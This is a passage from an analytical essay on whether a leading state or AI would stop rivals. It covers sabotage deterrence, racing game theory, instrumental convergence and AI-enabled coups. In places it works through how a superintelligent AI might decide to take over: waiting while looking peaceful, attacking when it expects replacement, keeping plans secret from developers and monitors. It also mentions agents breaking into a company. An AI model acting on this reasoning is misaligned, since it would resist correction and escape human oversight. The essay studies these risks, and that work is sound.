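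Recognising the danger in time is harder. Hendrycks suggests that rivals respond once thousands of AIs are doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this leaves very little time to respond and that automation increases gradually. If AI does 80 percent of the research this month and 82 percent the next, no single increase seems worth a war. A foreign spy would also have to judge how capable a new model was, which even its developers often couldn't predict.

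MIRI also finds the proposed solution circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to allow inspections, but without inspections, a country may not know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence explosion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. An early, limited act of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a threshold, but it doesn't help a country that misses the warning signs.

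MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restart training from a saved version and spread their work over several sites. In exercises that MIRI's author took part in, Chinese and American players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

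Past sabotage campaigns have had mixed results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, though not only because of sabotage, and North Korea did.

But sabotage can prevent one country from dominating the others without permanently stopping its project. If the leader is four months ahead and an attack delays it by six months, it falls two months behind. MIRI's objection is therefore stronger against the hope that MAIM will prevent superintelligence than against the narrower claim that it could prevent a single winner. The original leader would probably retaliate, and the two countries might delay each other for years.

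They might not do this peacefully. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country threatened with sabotage might continue anyway, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing it in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote them as also calling such threats unilateral and coercive, answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. The threatened government might disagree, particularly if it believed its project was peaceful.

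The danger could increase if projects became harder to sabotage quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security ruled out covert attacks and hacking, deterrence might depend entirely on missiles. Better security would then protect the leader from theft but make its rivals more likely to consider a physical attack. Delaney concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should leave AI companies somewhat vulnerable to hackers and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

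Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three parts, using a Chinese response to an American project as the example:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

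Together these give a chance of about 25 percent. The estimates are one person's judgement, but they show how MAIM could fail even if a decisive advantage is possible. China might not believe in the danger until it was too late, might be too afraid of war to act, or might expect to catch up by stealing the leader's models.

The leader's rivals may not have time to react if the explosion lasts only days, and may have no reason to if it lasts many years. Delaney thinks an explosion lasting months or years would be slow enough for China to notice but possibly fast enough to give the United States a decisive advantage. Most current forecasts fall in this range, which makes conflict a more serious possibility than it would be in a much faster or slower explosion.

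### How the belief makes racing dangerous

A government that mistakenly believes in a decisive advantage could still start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence so that China doesn't get a decisive advantage first. They accept the argument's assumptions for the sake of discussion and argue that those assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

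If superintelligence would let one state defeat all the others, a rival's project threatens national survival. A limited attack on the rival's data centres may then seem less risky than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

A leader could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't need to race them. It could try to hide its progress, though this would be difficult for a project that needed enormous data centres and power supplies. Its rivals might also hold off attacking because they thought they could win, but then the race would be so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing. Espionage creates a similar problem, because the leader can't keep its advantage if rivals can steal its work,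 but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

The same assumptions also make the AI itself more dangerous. A system powerful enough to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. To get that far ahead, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving its developers little time to work out how to control it.

A government might understand all this and still race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will go ahead, and Chinese leaders who make the same calculation will too.

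Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could escape this because each would rather have both hold back than win the race itself. They illustrate the choice with the following pairs of values, which give the value to us first and to our rival second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **We race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

We do better by racing if the rival races, but much better by holding back if it holds back. This is a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if we think the rival is more than 11 percent likely to hold back too.

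The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman put at only 2 because the winner could still suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government that valued winning alone at 9 would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it held back itself. At 11, it would race regardless. So a government that believed, even wrongly, that it could win safely would have little reason to accept the argument. In a formal model from RAND, the decision is also a trade-off between the *perceived* benefits of moving first and the perceived risks.

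Trust would be easier if each side could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They may be too hopeful, since MIRI notes that progress in ordinary programming models also tends to make AI better at AI research. Inspectors might therefore find a commercial product that was already close to a forbidden one. MIRI would instead restrict advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to detect, though this would delay some useful AI.

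Governments could also make it less disastrous to fall behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient so that states have less to fear from a rival that reaches AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If resilience raised the value in the table from 0 to 1.5 for holding back while the rival races, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But a country can prepare to withstand only a limited advantage. If the leader's advantage were decisive, resilience might delay defeat without preventing it.

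## Why a leading agent might prevent rivals

An agent that could overpower everyone else might leave them alone, depending on what it wants, and nobody knows what a superintelligent AI would want. The usual argument is that its goal hardly matters, because an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to stop rivals from catching up.

Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008, when he claimed that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed the idea into two theses. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). For example, a superintelligence might want only to count grains of sand. According to the *instrumental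 convergence thesis*, some things are useful for so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

An agent that wants sand counted next year has a reason to still exist next year. Bostrom points out that it needn't protect a particular body or computer. An AI that can copy itself might accept the end of one copy if another with the same goals carried on. It would have a stronger reason to protect its goals, because the sand is less likely to get counted if somebody makes the AI want something else.

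The argument for preventing rivals then goes as follows:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and with an agent still around to pursue it.
2. A rival that caught up could take the leader's resources, destroy the leader or change its goals.
3. The leader's advantage is temporary, so it may never again be able to prevent this.
4. The leader will therefore act while it can.

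The conclusion depends on the other three claims as well as on how likely the leader is to succeed at stopping its rivals, what it would lose by failing, and how well it could do by living alongside them.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose the leading agent would control everything if it succeeded in preventing rivals, nothing if it tried and failed, and half of everything if it coexisted with them. A risk-neutral agent would act if its chance of success were above 50 percent, because it values a certain half exactly as much as a 50 percent chance of the whole. An agent with square-root utility, for which four times as much is only twice as good, would need a chance above about 71 percent. If the agent expected its rivals to leave it only a tenth, these thresholds would fall to 10 percent and about 32 percent.

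The general rule is:

chance of success needed = (value of coexisting − value of failing) / (value of succeeding − value of failing)

The table applies this rule to several kinds of agent. The numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates of any real system.

| Kind of agent | Rivals leave it half | Rivals leave it a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50% | 10% |
| Square-root utility | 71% | 32% |
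| Risk-neutral, but winning would destroy 30 percent of everything | 71% | 14% |
| Risk-neutral, but dislikes attacking others as much as losing 30 percent of everything | 80% | 40% |
| Fully satisfied with 1 percent of everything | 100% | 100% |

The leader's expectations about its rivals matter at least as much as its attitude to risk. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next week would have almost nothing to lose, so it might attack even with a small chance of success. Distrust could therefore lead an agent to attack even if it wasn't especially greedy.

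Deterrence works by making success less likely or failure worse. If coexisting with rivals would give a risk-neutral agent half as much as winning, and failing would be as bad as winning is good, the agent would need a 75 percent chance of success to justify trying to dominate them.

A leader that expects to lose its advantage has less reason to coexist with rivals, because rivals that catch up can take more. But acting at once isn't always its best option. A leader with a 60 percent chance of success today might expect 75 percent in two months and only 20 percent after its rivals catch up. It would do best to wait two months, and might look peaceful until then.

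### The American nuclear monopoly

American leaders faced a similar choice from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes two ways the country could have tried to make this advantage permanent. One was to threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike and, if necessary, carry it out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive war, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann. The other was to use its monopoly to set up an international authority that would stop anyone else from building the bomb.

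The American government tried a version of the gentler option in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and the United States would eventually have given up its own bombs. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed a country's punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union, which America and its allies could easily outvote, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

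The leader wanted to prevent rivals, but it let its monopoly end when they refused a treaty. Bostrom thinks many of the restraints on human leaders in this position wouldn't bind an AI.

One restraint on people is that they value each extra gain less than the one before, so few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value the trillionth as much as the first and take that bet. But intelligence doesn't make an AI risk-neutral. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a superintelligence could just as well be very cautious or want very little.

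An AI might have no moral limits, or it might have stricter ones than any president. Preventing rivals could also become less morally objectionable, for humans as well as AIs. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical technology that disarms every other country without killing anyone. A president who would never bomb Soviet cities might be willing to use it.

The biggest difference between an AI and a human government might be that the AI would face less internal opposition. A government planning a surprise attack needs ministers, generals and soldiers, any of whom might refuse or leak the plan, while a single AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone else. This advantage would be smaller if the AI still depended on people to run its factories, or if its own copies disagreed.

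These comparisons support only the claim that human restraints *need not* apply to an AI. Whether they would apply depends on how developers train it.

The American nuclear monopoly is also weak evidence about what a leader would do with a decisive advantage, because the United States may not have had one. It had about 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. American leaders also didn't know how soon their monopoly would end. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. We can't tell whether American leaders would have held back if they had expected an easy victory and known that their monopoly had only weeks left.

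### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people conflate three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor because they give at least some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

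The table lists this as the dislike of attacking others. An agent that disliked attacking as much as losing half of everything would never attack rivals that left it half, however good its chances of winning. A slight dislike would make little difference to a leader that was almost sure to win.

So an AI could find power useful and still not try to take over. Whether real systems will have strong enough scruples is much less clear. Thorstad cites a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as evidence that they might. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

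The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do partway through a long task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably also have explained why hacking is wrong. But that incident doesn't show that they wanted power for themselves.

### What an agent with random goals would do

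Some philosophers have tested instrumental convergence by asking what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia assigns a value to every complete way the world could go, and learning one of these values reveals nothing about the others.

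Given that we don't know Sia's goals, she is equally likely to prefer either action in a single choice between two. So if she can only attack her rivals or leave them alone, and no further choices follow, we have no more reason to expect an attack than peace.

But when Sia has more options or can choose again later, Gallow finds that she will tend to prefer actions that leave less to chance, keep her own desires, and choose paths that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and each day she can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait. The chance that the first day's prize is her favourite is one in ten, so if waiting has no downside, there is a 90 percent chance that she will wait.

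But Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources or even staying alive. With random desires, Sia would be more likely to play Russian roulette than to take a safe option if the safe option ended the game and each round she survived gave her another choice. He also doubts that she would usually want to eliminate people. A world with other agents may offer more choices than an empty one, and an attack could leave more to chance because nobody knows how people would respond.

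The tendency to keep her desires is the closest match to Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can choose freely between two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but will get the first if she changes them. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the three possible results, she has a two in three chance of preferring one in which she keeps her desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this part of the thesis in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent has less reason to fear that a rival might change the agent's goals.

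Gallow's model treats each complete history of the world as a separate object of desire, which is a weakness when we apply it to real AI. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi cares about one feature of the world and hardly at all about the rest. If seizing a data centre lets it calculate more digits, it will prefer to seize the data centre unless the attempt takes too many resources or is too risky. Training often rewards a particular result across many situations, so it could easily produce goals of this kind. But developers also reward systems for getting results honestly, which might produce preferences about methods too. Gallow reasonably concludes that we need to study what AI systems actually want.

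### Why near-absolute power is different

Predictions based on random goals also depend on how we count the options. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Shutdown is a dead end in the model, so most agents would avoid it. Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", which the agent can never leave but which contains a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. Counting options the same way, most agents would choose to go to Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent wouldn't care which sheep it counted, then the number of states was also a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

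In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of convergence. He defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything a second position allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position improves on the second in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

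Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which one leaves an agent more powerful without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the rest equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 percent, leaving the others at about 17 percent each.

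An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and wants to avoid the fourth will choose the first position, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, because it raises the chance of that outcome from 33 to 50 percent. Neither position is simply "more powerful", so we can't use the claim that agents seek power to predict which one they will choose.

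This problem disappears when the power at stake is absolute, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares only about outcomes can have no better position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so it will tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it would require too great a sacrifice. In a world of many comparable powers, where no agent can hope for near-complete control, we may learn little from convergence about what an agent will do.

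This is the best support for the claim that a leader would prevent rivals, because a decisive strategic advantage would bring near-absolute power within reach. It also means that an agent's motive to seek power depends on its ability to get it. An AI that showed no interest in power while people could easily stop it might behave differently once they couldn't.

But Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether developers can reliably align them. He also notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza and no reason to silence the others. They become rivals only when they want different toppings and won't defer to each other. Similarly, a leading agent whose goals were compatible with everyone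 else's would have little reason to stop others from becoming powerful.

### Modest goals and frightened agents

Many goals require few resources. If an agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world would delay the milk. An agent that needed 1 percent of the world's resources would gain nothing by taking the rest, so the argument from greed fails for such agents.

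An agent with modest goals could still have a reason to act against its rivals out of fear. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they will eventually take the little it needs. It would do better to try to overpower them if it were more than 95 percent likely to succeed. A modest agent would therefore be safe in most circumstances but might become dangerous when it had an overwhelming advantage and didn't trust its rivals. It might instead find an easier way to protect itself, such as a guarded store of resources or a treaty.

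An agent with modest goals has good reason to worry about a rival that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If neither agent can see what the other wants, each may suspect the worst. An uploaded person with modest wishes might also act to stop competition that would eventually destroy what she valued.

### Trade and bargaining

Strong countries and companies mostly trade with weaker ones instead of conquering them. Hoffman explains in *Paths to singleton* that conquest is expensive, and that a person's most valuable asset is often their ability to work, but enslaving them destroys much of it. Suppose a risk-neutral leader could keep half of everything without fighting, and would get nothing if it fought and lost. If winning would destroy 30 percent of everything, the leader would need a 71 percent chance of success to justify fighting, instead of 50 percent if winning destroyed nothing.

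Trade may protect people less well against an AI, because an AI that seized a rival's computers could run copies of itself on them and use them about as well as their owner did. The rival could design its systems to become useless if captured, and weaker agents could agree to punish any aggressor together. But these measures would have to be ready before the leader acted, and punishment would work only if the other agents were strong enough together to carry it out.

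Even when the leader is likely to win, both sides can usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 percent of everything. On average, a war would leave the leader with 72 percent of the original total and its rival with 8 percent. Any peaceful division that gives the leader between 72 and 92 percent is therefore better for both.

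A deal between the leader and a rival may be hard to keep, because the rival may demand half if it catches up, and the leader may take everything if it pulls further ahead. Bostrom suggests that AI systems might solve this by making promise-keeping a new final goal and letting others verify the change. This could work very well between AIs that understood each other's designs. People would have more trouble knowing whether to believe such a promise, because developers can't yet read an AI's goals reliably.

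Hoffman describes an even closer form of agreement, in which two AIs combine their goals. If the weaker one has 30 percent of their joint resources, the stronger one might change itself to want to spend up to 30 percent of the total on what the weaker one values, and the weaker one would then surrender without a fight.

Bargaining therefore weakens the prediction that a leader will destroy its rivals, but not the prediction that one power will end up in control. A merged AI might be a singleton and would still have a reason to prevent new rivals. People would benefit from such a deal only if they had something to offer or one of the AIs cared about them.

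### Copies that disagree

A superintelligent system would probably run as many copies, so the leader might be more like an organisation than a person. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one. If that is wrong, an AI would face some of the internal opposition that restrains governments.

Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 copies to cooperate and each has a 1 percent chance of warning the developers. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them gives a warning is about 1 in 23,000.

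But identical copies in similar situations wouldn't decide independently. If one was willing to keep the secret, most of the others probably would be too. Disagreement is more likely among copies that have spent a long time on different jobs, for the reasons Hanson gave about uploads. It is also more likely if each copy cares about its own survival and resources, because copies that each want as much as possible for themselves are rivals, even though they have the same goal in a sense.

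A developer could also use an AI with different training to watch the leading system. This would make it harder for that system to keep a plan secret, unless the two AIs came to an agreement. Disagreement among copies is therefore a possible defence, but developers can't assume it will happen without their help.

### When people direct the leading system

These objections are all about what an AI would want. They matter much less if the AI does what its owners tell it to, because then the motive is human. People have attempted hundreds of coups since the Second World War, so we don't need a theory of instrumental convergence to believe that some people want power and would remove anyone who threatened it.

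Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They are most concerned about three possibilities:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the head of state personally rather than to the law.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden when the government or army started using them. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
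- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Better control over AI doesn't remove the danger that someone will use it to seize power. An AI that obeyed its operator perfectly would never seize power for itself, but it would carry out a coup if the operator ordered one. An AI with scruples of its own might refuse, which is a reason not to aim for complete obedience. But an operator who could retrain the AI might remove its scruples first.

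The restraints on American leaders in the 1940s would still affect the people giving the orders. Most heads of state and company directors have comfortable lives and a lot to lose, and many would be horrified by the idea of seizing control. But a president who expects to go to prison after losing the next election has little to lose, and so might attempt a coup even with a poor chance of success.

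Preventing rivals takes only one willing person with enough control over the AI. Suppose that 15 people in leading companies and governments could at some point order the AI to do this, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is willing is about 54 percent. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows why the good character of a typical leader is not much protection.

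Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend designing AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Requiring several people to approve important orders would bring back some of the internal opposition that automation removes. If three people had to approve an order and each independently had a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of approval would be about 1 in 8,000. The protection would be weaker in practice, because a leader might appoint friends or threaten the others.

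A coup wouldn't by itself let a dictator overpower other countries. But if the country already had a decisive strategic advantage, the new ruler would gain it. The ruler would also have a known human motive for preventing rivals, the wish to stay in power, which is the strongest reason that any of these arguments provides.
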